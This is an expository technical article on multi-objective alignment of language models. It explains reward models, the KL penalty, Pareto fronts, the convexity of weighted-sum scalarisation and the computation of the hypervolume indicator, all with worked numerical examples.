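# Hypervolume maximisation as an objective for multi-objective alignment of large language models

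## Several reward models and one language model

Hypervolume maximisation is a technique from multi-objective optimisation, the field of mathematics that deals with problems where improving one measure of quality may worsen another. It searches for a set of solutions instead of a single best one, and scores the set by how much of the space of possible outcomes it covers. *Multi-Objective Alignment of Large Language Models Through Hypervolume Maximization* (Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues, 2024) applies the technique to alignment, the training that fits a language model's behaviour to what people want from it. The measures of quality there include helpfulness and harmlessness.

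### One model, one reward

Given some text, a large language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. It generates a response by repeatedly picking a token and adding it to the text. The probability of the whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so for any prompt $x$ the model fixes a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$ for every response $y$. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns from scores for its actions, such a rule is called a policy, with the prompt as the situation and the response as the action. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that many alignment methods simplify further by treating each prompt as a separate problem with one response and one score.

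A model that has only learned to predict text makes a poor assistant. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) compares how two models continue the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's open model, names George W. Bush and then produces text about Florida politics, a gambling law and the rights of plant breeders. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, gives only the name and the dates of his two terms.

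That further training classically has three stages. First, the model learns to imitate good responses written by people. Then people compare pairs of responses, and a second model learns to predict their choices. Finally, the language model responds to new prompts and is trained on the second model's scores. According to Lambert, InstructGPT, the OpenAI system that set the pattern, used roughly 10,000 examples for imitation, 33,000 prompts with compared responses and 31,000 prompts for the final stage. Recent recipes have many more stages, and some of their rewards come from a rule, such as a program that checks the answer to a mathematics problem.

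The model that does the scoring is the reward model. It is usually a language model itself, with the final layer replaced by one that outputs a single number $r(x,y)$. Its training data are comparisons because people find it much easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an ideal answer or to grade one on an absolute scale. To get from comparisons to numbers, developers commonly assume the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired contests:

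$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

If two responses have equal rewards, the formula gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. If one leads by 2 points, its chance rises to about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible.

Only the difference between two rewards appears in the formula. Adding five points to every response's reward would leave the predictions unchanged, so comparisons cannot determine where zero lies on the scale, as Liu and colleagues stress. The size of a point does not measure importance either. A one-point lead means odds of about 2.7 to 1 that people will prefer the response, and those odds depend on how consistently the annotators agreed. A point of helpfulness is therefore not comparable to a point of harmlessness. This matters only when someone combines two reward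 models.

With a reward model in hand, the standard training objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\, r(x,y) \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big) \Big]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over prompts from a collection $\mathcal{D}$ and over the policy's responses to them, so the first term is the average reward. The second term is the KL penalty, which lowers the objective when the policy moves away from a starting policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, usually the model after the imitation stage. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of $\log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ over the new policy's own responses, and it is zero when the two policies agree. If training makes a response ten times as probable, its log ratio is $\log 10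 \approx 2.3$, and with $\beta = 0.1$ the penalty for that response is 0.23 points of reward. A larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$.

The penalty is used because the reward model is an imperfect stand-in for human judgement. Without the penalty, a policy can drift towards odd text that the reward model rates highly but people dislike. Lambert describes much of the research on this kind of training as the study of how best to use a "KL budget", the distance from the starting model that a developer allows.

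Several algorithms can optimise this objective. For years the usual choice was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how far each update moves the policy. A common alternative is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples a group of responses to each prompt and subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, usually dividing the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training then makes responses with above-average rewards more probable and those with below-average rewards less probable.

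### Several rewards

People want several things from a model, and these can conflict. Mukherjee and colleagues give the example of the prompt "Help me to lower my taxes". A response that explained how to evade tax would be helpful in the narrow sense but harmful, because evasion is illegal. Advice to move to a country with lower rates would be harmless but useless to most people. A reward model for helpfulness and another for harmlessness would rank these two responses in opposite orders, but the training objective above uses only one reward, $r$.

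$J$ is the number of objectives. Each response receives $J$ scores, which form its reward vector $\big(r_1(x,y), \dots, r_J(x,y)\big)$. A policy's reward vector contains the average scores of its responses. Mukherjee and colleagues work with two or three objectives at a time, drawn from helpfulness, harmlessness, humour, faithfulness to a source text and freedom from invented facts.

Two numbers always have an order, and two lists of numbers may not. What remains is dominance, also called Pareto dominance after the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto. A vector $u$ dominates a vector $v$ if

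$$u_j \ge v_j \text{ for every } j, \quad\text{and}\quad u_j > v_j \text{ for at least one } j.$$

Emmerich and Deutz (2018), in *A tutorial on multiobjective optimization*, give the same definition with the signs reversed, because optimisation textbooks tend to minimise costs where alignment researchers maximise rewards. The Pareto front is the set of attainable vectors that no other attainable vector dominates. Here are five invented responses to one prompt, with higher scores better on both counts:

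| Response | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Dominated by |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 1 | none |
| B | 5 | 5 | none |
| C | 2 | 9 | none |
| D | 4 | 4 | B |
| E | 2 | 7 | C |

B dominates D because it scores higher on both measures. C dominates E because it ties with E on helpfulness and scores higher on harmlessness. (Emmerich and Deutz would still call E weakly non-dominated, since no response in the table beats it on both scores.) If the model can produce only these five responses, the Pareto front consists of A, B and C, and nobody who cares only about these two scores has a reason to pick D or E. Dominance does not rank A, B and C against each other. A is far more helpful than C but also far more harmful, and the definition gives no way to decide whether that is a good exchange.

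The front depends on which responses the model can produce, so training can change it. If the model learns to write a sixth response, a thorough list of lawful deductions that scores 9 on both objectives, that response dominates the other five. The front shrinks to one point, and the objectives no longer conflict for this prompt. The tax example therefore shows that two objectives can conflict, not that they must. The conflict returns when one policy has to serve thousands of prompts and gives up a little of one quality on some of them to gain more of another.

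Averaging also makes the front for policies differ from the front for responses. A policy that gives A half the time and C half the time averages 5.5 on helpfulness and 5 on harmlessness. On those averages, it dominates a policy that always gives B, although it never gives a balanced answer.

Miettinen, Hakanen and Podkopaev (2016), in *Interactive Nonlinear Multiobjective Optimization Methods*, warn that the real set of best compromises may stay unknown when an objective function only approximates an unknown one. A reward model is such an approximation. A front computed from reward scores shows which responses cannot be ranked by those scores without further information, and people's own judgements might well give a different front.

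### Choosing before the search or after it

To choose a single model from a front, someone has to prefer one trade-off to the others. Emmerich and Deutz classify methods by when that person states the preference. In an a priori method, the person states it before the search, for example as a weight for each objective. The weights turn each reward vector into one number, so any two solutions can be compared and the algorithm can search for a single optimum. An a posteriori method searches using only dominance and produces a range of non-dominated solutions, from which the person then picks one. Interactive methods alternate between producing a few solutions and getting the person's reaction.

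*Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance* (2021), a paper on multi-objective reinforcement learning, describes the a posteriori approach in three phases: learning a set of policies, having the user select one, and executing it. The user's preferences need to be known only in the selection phase.

Mukherjee and colleagues argue against fixing the trade-off between objectives before training. People's preferences may be unknown at that stage or hard to put into numbers, and a stated preference doesn't translate simply into a model's behaviour, because neither rewards nor policies respond in proportion. A product manager may believe that helpfulness matters twice as much as harmlessness, but it is hard to predict what kind of model training with weights of two to one will produce.

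Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, make the same complaint about reinforcement learning in general. An engineer who wants to double the average output of a power system cannot simply double the reward for output, since the outcome may not follow the weight in any simple way. Instead, the engineer sets some weights, trains, checks the behaviour, and repeats with adjusted weights until the result seems acceptable, though weights that nobody tried might have produced a much better policy. Hayes and colleagues also object that this procedure leaves the decision to the wrong people. A government should decide how to balance irrigation against flood risk at a water reservoir, but the person tuning the reward function ends up deciding it.

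Their best evidence is a pair of studies on controlling a wet clutch, which should engage quickly and smoothly. The earlier study used one combined reward and got acceptable results. The later one compared policies from several ways of combining the two aims and found some that were better than those reported in the earlier study. This single case from mechanical engineering proves little about language models, but it does show that better policies can exist even when one combined reward gives acceptable results.

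People may also not have a settled preference to report. Miettinen and colleagues observe that decision makers who see actual solutions learn how the objectives depend on each other and learn about their own preferences, which they may then change. This is an argument for interactive methods, but it also applies in part to a posteriori methods, where the person also sees solutions before choosing one.

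Choosing weights early is not always a mistake. *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (2019), a survey, separates situations by what is known about the user's utility function, the rule that turns a reward vector into a single value for that user. If the function is known before learning starts, the objectives can in principle be combined immediately, and training many policies would waste effort. If it becomes known only later, combining them early is undesirable. Sometimes the function never becomes explicit, so there is no formula to put into the training objective. Waiting also has drawbacks. Effort goes into training policies that nobody picks, and someone must compare all the policies, which gets hard with more than two objectives because a flat chart can no longer show the front.

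A weighted sum can serve in either an a priori or an a posteriori method, because the two classes differ in when someone makes the choice. Mukherjee and colleagues class the earlier multi-objective methods for language models as a priori because each takes a vector of weights, either in training or when the model answers. Miettinen and colleagues list the weighting method among the a posteriori ones. A developer can run it with many different weights and present the results for someone to choose from.

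Maximising a weighted sum means finding the policy with the highest value of $w_1 r_1 + \dots + w_J r_J$, where the $r_j$ are the policy's average rewards and the $w_j$ are weights chosen beforehand. Maximising the dominated volume means finding a set of policies whose reward vectors together dominate as much of the reward space above a chosen lower bound as possible.

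## What a weighted sum of rewards can reach

The usual way to train one language model on several rewards is to put their weighted sum in place of the single reward in the standard objective. Mukherjee and colleagues call this MORLHF, for multi-objective reinforcement learning from human feedback:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)} \sum_{j=1}^{J} w_j\, r_j(x,y) \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big) \Big]$$

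The weights are non-negative and add up to 1. *Many Preferences, Few Policies* (2026) explains that weighting each response's scores and then averaging over responses gives the same result as averaging first and then weighting. The developer can therefore compute one number per response and use it as the reward in PPO or GRPO, as if it came from a single reward model.

*MetaAligner* (2024) trained a separate reward model for each objective, seven across two datasets, starting each from the small language model GPT-2 Large. It then fine-tuned Llama 2 Chat 7B on the highest-ranked responses in the data and ran PPO on the equally weighted sum of the rewards, with a KL penalty. Using different weights would have required another PPO run.

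### How the methods use their weights

For any fixed weights, the best policy has an exact formula. Write $s(x,y) = \sum_j w_j r_j(x,y)$ for a response's weighted score. Then the optimum is

$$\pi_w(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{s(x,y)}{\beta}\right),$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this formula for $s(x,y)$ and substituting it into the objective shows why. For each prompt, the objective becomes $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_w)$. The first term does not depend on the policy, and the divergence is zero only when $\pi = \pi_w$. *On Multi-objective Policy Optimization as a Tool for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) has the same form for a single step of policy improvement, with the current policy in place of the starting one.

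Training multiplies each response's starting probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its weighted score. With $\beta = 0.1$, if one response scores 0.1 points higher than another, training multiplies its odds against the other by about 2.7.

MODPO, or multi-objective direct preference optimisation, uses the formula in reverse. Direct preference optimisation trains a language model on comparisons without first fitting a reward model, because the ratio between new and old probabilities already implies a reward:

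$$s(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The last term cancels when people compare two responses to the same prompt. MODPO fits the comparisons on one objective and adds a margin for how much the responses differ on the others. It targets the same optimum as MORLHF and also needs a training run for every weight vector.

Rewarded soups avoid those repeated runs. A developer trains $J$ policies, one per objective, then averages their parameters to get $\hat\theta(w) = \sum_j w_j \theta_j$. Any new weights then give a new model with almost no extra computation. But averaging two networks' parameters is not the same as averaging their response probabilities, and nothing guarantees that the result maximises the weighted sum. Li, Ju and Shroff (*How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?*, 2024) point out that the known proof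 of optimality requires each reward to be a quadratic function of the parameters, a condition they call highly restrictive.

During training, Rewards-in-Context (RiC) puts each response's reward scores into its prompt, and the model learns by imitation which kind of response goes with which scores. At inference time, the user's weights are converted into target scores. For $J$ objectives, a weight of at least $1/J$ sets the target to the highest reward on that objective, and a smaller weight sets it proportionately lower. With two objectives and weights of 0.25 and 0.75, the targets are halfway up the range on the first and the maximum on the second. Equal weights set both targets to the maximum, even if no response achieves both. RiC never multiplies a reward by a weight, so the geometry of weighted sums doesn't apply to it directly.

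### Supported points

With two objectives, each attainable reward vector can be plotted as a point, with the first reward on the horizontal axis and the second on the vertical. All points with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line whose slope depends only on the weights. Maximising the sum means sliding this line outwards, without turning it, to the last attainable point or points it touches. With three objectives the line becomes a plane, and with more than three it becomes a hyperplane.

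A point is supported if it maximises some weighted sum of the rewards. If the weights are all positive, the point is also on the Pareto front, because any vector that dominated it would have a higher weighted sum. But the front can contain unsupported points, which lie in dents and do not maximise any weighted sum.

Take three responses to one prompt, scored from 0 to 1 on two objectives: A = (0.9, 0.1), B = (0.45, 0.45) and C = (0.1, 0.9). None dominates another. With weight $w$ on the first objective and $1-w$ on the second, their weighted scores are

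$$s(A) = 0.1 + 0.8w, \qquad s(B) = 0.45, \qquad s(C) = 0.9 - 0.8w.$$

| Weight $w$ | A | B | C | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.26 | 0.45 | 0.74 | C |
| 0.4 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.58 | C |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 | A and C |
| 0.6 | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.42 | A |
| 0.8 | 0.74 | 0.45 | 0.26 | A |

A scores at least 0.5 when $w$ is at least 0.5, and C scores at least 0.5 when $w$ is at most 0.5. B always scores 0.45, so it is never the best response, however many weights we try.

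Whether the balanced response B can win depends on how good it is. If B improves to (0.55, 0.55), it has the highest weighted sum for every $w$ between about 0.44 and 0.56. B can win outright only if it lies above the segment from A to C, which passes through (0.5, 0.5).

Someone may still have good reason to want B. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2013) describes a mine owner who can send equipment to a site with one mineral, a site with another, or a poorer site with both. The owner prefers the poorer site because it partly satisfies clients with different interests. No pair of mineral prices would make that site the most profitable, so no weighted sum of the two quantities can represent this preference.

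This is the source of the common complaint that linear scalarisation misses the non-convex parts of a front. Shah and Jeewa (2025) repeat the complaint in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* and examine it in a simple game where a submarine looks for treasure. More valuable treasure lies further away and each step costs a point, which gives a front that bends inwards. They trained an agent with eleven weightings, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and repeated every run ten times. Across their environments, the success of weighted methods depended heavily on the shape of the front. A trained agent in such a game follows one fixed route to one treasure, but language models usually sample their responses, which changes what a weighted sum can reach.

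### Tossing a coin between policies

Suppose a developer has two policies, $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$. For every incoming prompt, a biased coin sends the request to $\pi_1$ with probability $\lambda$ and to $\pi_2$ otherwise. The combination is itself a policy, with probabilities

$$\pi_\lambda(y \mid x) = \lambda\, \pi_1(y \mid x) + (1-\lambda)\, \pi_2(y \mid x).$$

Let $R_j(\pi)$ be a policy's average reward on objective $j$. An average reward is a sum of scores multiplied by probabilities, so

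$$R_j(\pi_\lambda) = \lambda R_j(\pi_1) + (1-\lambda) R_j(\pi_2) \quad \text{for every } j.$$

As $\lambda$ varies from 0 to 1, the reward vector of the combination traces the whole segment between the other two. A set that contains the segment between any two of its points is convex, so the reward vectors of unrestricted stochastic policies form a convex set.

If the set of attainable reward vectors is convex, every point $p$ on its Pareto front is supported. No attainable vector beats $p$ on every objective, so the attainable set does not overlap the set of vectors that do. Both sets are convex, so a hyperplane through $p$ separates them. None of the weights that define the hyperplane can be negative, since a large enough gain on an objective with a negative weight would move a vector that beats $p$ to the attainable set's side. With these weights, no attainable vector has a higher weighted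 sum than $p$.

In the example, choosing between A and C with a fair coin gives average rewards of (0.5, 0.5), which dominate B's (0.45, 0.45). As with the five responses earlier, B is on the front for responses but not for policies. This is a good reason not to select B with the weighted sum, at least if averages are what matter.

The same is true of multi-step decision problems with finitely many situations and actions. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies*, prove that the attainable vectors of stochastic policies form a convex polytope, a solid with flat faces such as a cube. Every Pareto-optimal stochastic policy can therefore be reached with some choice of positive weights. For deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same situation, they construct a case where some Pareto-optimal policies cannot be reached with any weights.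 Li and colleagues prove the polytope result for problems that discount future rewards, and Luo and Pappas (2026), in *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*, prove it for problems that use the long-run average. In both settings, deterministic policies attain the corners of the polytope, and mixtures of them attain the other points.

Roijers and colleagues concluded that if the user's preference is linear, or if stochastic policies are acceptable, it is enough to find policies that are optimal for some weighting of the rewards. The full Pareto front is necessary only when someone wants several policies to choose from, has a non-linear preference and insists on deterministic policies. They call this surprising because researchers routinely take the Pareto front as the goal.

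Language models fit the stochastic case. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) follows the usual formal convention of treating a language model as any rule that assigns each prompt a distribution over responses. Any distribution over whole responses can be written as a product of next-token probabilities, so a single network with enough capacity could generate token by token and still match the distribution that the coin toss produces.

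With many prompts, even a deterministic policy can get close to any point on the segment between A and C. If there are 1,000 equally common prompts, each with the same three scored responses, a policy that gives A on 500 and C on the other 500 averages exactly (0.5, 0.5). Changing one prompt from C to A moves each average by only 0.0008, so the gaps along the segment are tiny. Roijers and colleagues report an older example of the same effect over time, with three actions worth (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). Alternating between the first two dominates repeating the third if a reward one step later keeps more than half its value.

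### What the KL penalty changes

The argument so far ignored the KL penalty, and MORLHF has one. The penalty doesn't bring the dents back, because the KL divergence is itself convex:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\lambda \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \;\le\; \lambda D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_1 \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + (1-\lambda) D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_2 \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

A mixture of two policies is never further from the starting policy in KL divergence than the two are on average, because the function $p \log (p/q)$ is convex in $p$ (its second derivative, $1/p$, is positive).

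If a developer sets a fixed KL budget, any mixture of two policies within the budget is also within it, so the permitted policies form a convex set, and so do their reward vectors. If the developer instead subtracts a KL penalty from every objective, giving $F_j(\pi) = R_j(\pi) - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ with the divergence averaged over prompts, a mixture of two policies scores at least as well on each $F_j$ as the average of their scores, weighted as in the mixture. The set of these penalised vectors, together with everything they dominate, is therefore also convex. Because the weights add up to 1, the weighted sum of the $F_j$ is the MORLHF objective. Every Pareto-optimal trade-off between penalised rewards is therefore the solution of MORLHF for some weights.

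The two fronts differ, though. Keeping $\beta$ fixed while changing the weights doesn't keep the KL divergence fixed, so varying the weights alone may not trace the front for a given KL budget. A developer also has to vary $\beta$ to cover all the compromises between the rewards and closeness to the starting policy.

The penalty also keeps B from vanishing. Suppose the starting policy gives A, B and C a third each and the two objectives have equal weights. With $\beta = 0.1$, the formula for the optimal policy gives A and C about 38% each and B 23%. With $\beta = 0.01$, B falls to 0.3%. The result also depends on the starting policy. If it gave B 98% of the probability and the others 1% each, B would keep about 97% at $\beta = 0.1$ and about 25% at $\beta = 0.01$. So although no weights give B the highest weighted score, a model trained with a sizeable penalty may still produce B most of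 the time if the starting model did.

### Where weights still give poor control

Convexity guarantees that suitable weights exist, but those weights may not single out one compromise. Qiu and colleagues illustrate this with two actions worth (0.2, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.2). The front of stochastic policies is the straight segment between them. Any weight above 0.5 on the first objective selects (0.8, 0.2), any weight below 0.5 selects (0.2, 0.8), and at exactly 0.5 every mixture ties, so an optimiser given equal weights may return any of them. Qiu and colleagues prefer Tchebycheff scalarisation, which minimises the largest weighted shortfall from the best score on any objective and can select each point on the segment.

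This problem gets worse with more objectives. A flat face of a three-dimensional front corresponds to a single weight vector, so random sampling will almost surely miss it. Li and colleagues conclude that sampling weights is a poor way to reconstruct an exact front.

A KL penalty softens the jump because it gives each weight vector a unique optimum that changes continuously. A larger $\beta$ softens it more. In the three-response example with a uniform starting policy and $\beta = 0.01$, moving $w$ from 0.45 to 0.55 takes the policy from giving C more than 99.9% of the time to giving A more than 99.9% of the time. With $\beta = 0.1$, the same change raises A only from 24% to 54%. Variety among prompts should also help, because prompts with different scores would switch responses at different weights, so the policy's average rewards would change more gradually. A developer who finds a flat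 stretch can train a model for each end and route requests between them, but must then run both models.

Limited capacity is a more basic problem. The convexity theorems allow every possible distribution over responses, but a real network can represent only some. For example, a network might have a single parameter that shifts nearly all the probability from response A through B to C as it increases. Its reward vectors then follow a path that bends inwards at B, so no choice of reward weights would select B. Choosing at random between two copies with different parameter values would restore the missing segment, but a single copy could not reproduce that mixture. A network with billions of parameters is far more flexible, and experiments are needed to show how closely it can approach the convex front.

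Training may also fail to find the best policy that the network can represent. Mukherjee and colleagues worry that two runs with different weights may end in similar local maxima, where no small change improves the policy even though better policies exist. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns more generally against carrying guarantees over from convex problems. Blackwell's theorem on games with several payoffs assumes a convex target and exact best responses, whereas alignment in practice optimises a neural network using learned estimates of value.

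### The non-convexity claim for language models

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, cite Roijers and colleagues for the claim that fixed weights provably fail to capture non-convex Pareto fronts. They say this failure becomes critical in online training of language models. They expect non-convexity because sampled responses create a highly non-linear, non-convex relation between a network's parameters and its objectives.

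That relation is non-convex, but the claim about weights holds only if the set of reward vectors is non-convex, which is a separate condition. Suppose a policy with one parameter $\theta$ gives A with probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$ and C otherwise. Its first average reward, $0.1 + 0.8p$, follows an S-shaped curve as $\theta$ increases, so it is neither convex nor concave in $\theta$. But its reward vectors still lie on a straight line between those of C and A. *SURF* (2026) uses the same distinction when it rewrites a multi-objective problem in terms of hidden variables without changing the Pareto front.

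The convexity theorems allow every stochastic policy and assume the exact maximum is found for each weight vector. Lu and colleagues instead trained single networks for a limited number of steps and compared checkpoints saved along the way. Their networks could have a non-convex front, since no theorem rules it out for a restricted class of policies. But the survey they cite doesn't show that they do, because its case for needing the full front is about deterministic policies.

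Their experiments do not settle the matter. They rewarded accuracy, conciseness and clarity on mathematics problems, and compared their method with three fixed weightings: half the weight on accuracy, equal weights, and a quarter on accuracy. With Qwen3-8B and GRPO, their gradient-based method, which adjusts the weights during training, averaged 83.6% accuracy, 650 tokens and a clarity score of 0.98. The accuracy-focused weighting had the same accuracy, but used 831 tokens and scored 0.948 on clarity. These are averages over the non-dominated checkpoints of each run. The gradient-based runs had no KL penalty, so the penalty cannot explain the difference.

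Results like these are better evidence of unfinished optimisation than of a dent. Suppose a run with fixed positive weights ends at a vector $v$, and another method reaches a vector $u$ that dominates it. Then $u$ also has a higher weighted sum than $v$ under the same weights, so the fixed run failed to maximise its own objective. Showing a dent would require finding a non-dominated vector that no choice of weights can reach, even when each run reaches its maximum, and three weightings are far too few for that. The reported figures are also only a rough guide to the training rewards, because the conciseness reward was pass or fail, while the table gives response length.

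Lu and colleagues offer another explanation, which does not require a non-convex Pareto front. Conciseness improved quickly and then levelled off while accuracy still needed training, so fixed weights kept directing updates to an objective with little left to gain. Their negative results fit this explanation too. On Ministral-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, shorter responses were consistently less accurate, and changing the weights during training brought limited gains. If changing the weights helped by reaching unsupported trade-offs, we would expect the advantage to appear in models like these, where the objectives conflict.

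### Average rewards and individual responses

The convexity results all concern average rewards. The A/C lottery averages (0.5, 0.5) but never produces a response with those scores. In the earlier tax example, half the users get advice on evading tax and the other half get advice to move abroad. This policy averages better on both objectives than one that gives everyone a mediocre but lawful answer.

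Roijers and colleagues raise the problem for medicine, where flipping a coin to decide a patient's treatment may be inappropriate. Whether a lottery is acceptable depends on what the user values. Let $u$ be the user's utility function. One can apply it to the policy's average rewards, $u(\mathbb{E}[r])$, or apply it to every response and then average, $\mathbb{E}[u(r)]$. Researchers call these scalarised expected returns and expected scalarised returns. Suppose a user cares about whichever score is lower, so that $u(r) = \min(r_1, r_2)$:

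| Policy | Average rewards | Utility of the averages | Average utility of responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Always B | (0.45, 0.45) | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| A or C, by fair coin | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.50 | 0.10 |

The lottery is the best of the three on one reading and ties for worst on the other. If $u$ is a weighted sum, the two readings always give the same result. Roijers and colleagues give a similar case with a Tchebycheff function and successive rewards of (0, 3) and (3, 0). The function returns its maximum of 0 when applied to their total, (3, 3), but its values sum to −3.03 when it is applied to each reward separately.

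Both readings are useful. A company that pays for computing power cares about the average length of responses, since a long response and a short one together cost as much as two of medium length. For harm, individual responses matter, because the person who follows the advice on tax evasion gains nothing from the caution that another user received.

When individual responses matter, the remedy is fairly simple for a developer who can write down $u$. Since $u(r(x,y))$ is just another score for a response, ordinary reinforcement learning can maximise its average. With the minimum as the reward, B is the best of the three responses. The developer can also keep the two original rewards and add the minimum as a third objective. If the first two share the remaining weight equally, B scores highest for any weight above one eighth on the third.

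## The hypervolume indicator and how it is computed

A weighted sum scores one reward vector at a time. The hypervolume indicator scores a set of them together. Each reward vector $v$ in the set marks out a box in reward space, with one corner at $v$ and the opposite corner at a reference point $z$ that the developer picks beforehand. The box contains every combination of rewards between the two corners, and $v$ is at least as good as all of them. The hypervolume is the volume that the boxes cover together, counting overlaps once:

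$$\mathrm{HV}(v_1,\dots,v_K) = \mathrm{vol}\left(\bigcup_{k=1}^{K}\, [z_1, v_{k1}] \times \cdots \times [z_J, v_{kJ}]\right)$$

Here $v_{kj}$ is the reward of the $k$-th vector on objective $j$. With two objectives, the boxes are rectangles and the hypervolume is an area. A vector at or below $z$ on any objective adds no volume. The $K$ vectors can be the scores of $K$ responses to one prompt or the average rewards of $K$ policies.

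### Working out an area

With the reference point at (0, 0), the boxes for the earlier responses A = (0.9, 0.1), B = (0.45, 0.45) and C = (0.1, 0.9) have areas of 0.09, 0.2025 and 0.09. These add up to 0.3825, but the boxes overlap, so the area of their union is smaller.

One way to find the union is to sort the responses by their first reward. The upper edge of the covered region then goes down in steps, like a staircase, and vertical cuts at each step give strips that do not overlap:

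| Strip under | From | To | Height | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.1575 |
| A | 0.45 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.045 |

The total is 0.2925.

Inclusion-exclusion gives the same answer without sorting. The overlap of several boxes is itself a box, and its far corner has the lowest of their rewards on each objective. A and B overlap in a box with its corner at (0.45, 0.1), which has an area of 0.045. B and C also share 0.045, and A and C share 0.01. Subtracting these three removes the area common to all three boxes once too often, so we add it back:

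$$0.3825 - (0.045 + 0.045 + 0.01) + 0.01 = 0.2925$$

For any number of vectors that lie at or above the reference point, the formula is

$$\mathrm{HV} = \sum_{\emptyset \neq T \subseteq \{1,\dots,K\}} (-1)^{|T|+1} \prod_{j=1}^{J} \Big(\min_{k \in T} v_{kj} - z_j\Big),$$

with one term for every non-empty subset $T$ of the vectors. Mukherjee and colleagues use this form as their training objective.

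A vector's hypervolume contribution is the volume it adds to what the set already covers. A and C alone cover an area of 0.17. B adds 0.1225, the area of the square between (0.1, 0.1) and (0.45, 0.45). This increases the covered area by 72%, even though no choice of weights makes B the best of the three responses.

A contribution also depends on what else is in the set. Suppose we add D = (0.4, 0.4). B dominates D, so the area stays at 0.2925 and D contributes nothing. But D covers most of the square that only B covered before, so B's contribution drops from 0.1225 to 0.0325. If the set contained two copies of B, removing either one would leave the area unchanged. A low contribution can therefore mean that a response is poor, or that it is good but close to another response in the set.

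### From measuring algorithms to guiding them

Evolutionary algorithms maintain a population of candidate solutions, vary them at random and keep the better ones. On a problem with several objectives, they return a set of solutions, and when two algorithms return different sets, often neither set is better in every respect. Eckart Zitzler and Lothar Thiele proposed hypervolume in the late 1990s as a way to compare such sets. *The Hypervolume Indicator* (Guerreiro, Fonseca and Paquete, 2020) reports that it was first called the "size of the space covered" and is also known as the S-metric or Lebesgue measure.

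Researchers soon used the measure within the algorithms as well, and in 2005 Michael Emmerich, Nicola Beume and Boris Naujoks made it a selection criterion. Their algorithm adds one new solution to the population at a time, then discards whichever of the lowest-ranked solutions reduces the volume least when removed. Mukherjee and colleagues cite this work as the origin of their objective.

Researchers choose hypervolume mainly because it agrees with dominance. Guerreiro and colleagues call set A better than set B if, for every vector in B, A has one that is at least as good on all objectives, and the reverse does not hold. A then has the larger hypervolume. In *Multiplicative Approximations, Optimal Hypervolume Distributions, and the Choice of the Reference Point*, Friedrich, Neumann and Thyssen (2018) call this property strict Pareto compliance and describe hypervolume as the only common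 indicator that has it.

This holds because the better set covers everything that the worse set covers and also contains some vector $a$ that no vector in the worse set matches on every objective. Each vector in the worse set scores below $a$ on at least one objective, so a small enough box just below $a$ lies outside all of their boxes, and the better set covers this extra volume. The small box has to fit above the reference point, so $a$ must exceed $z$ on every objective. Adding a response with scores (0.95, 0) to A, B and C makes the set better by the definition, because no other response scores as high on the first objective, but the area is still 0.2925.

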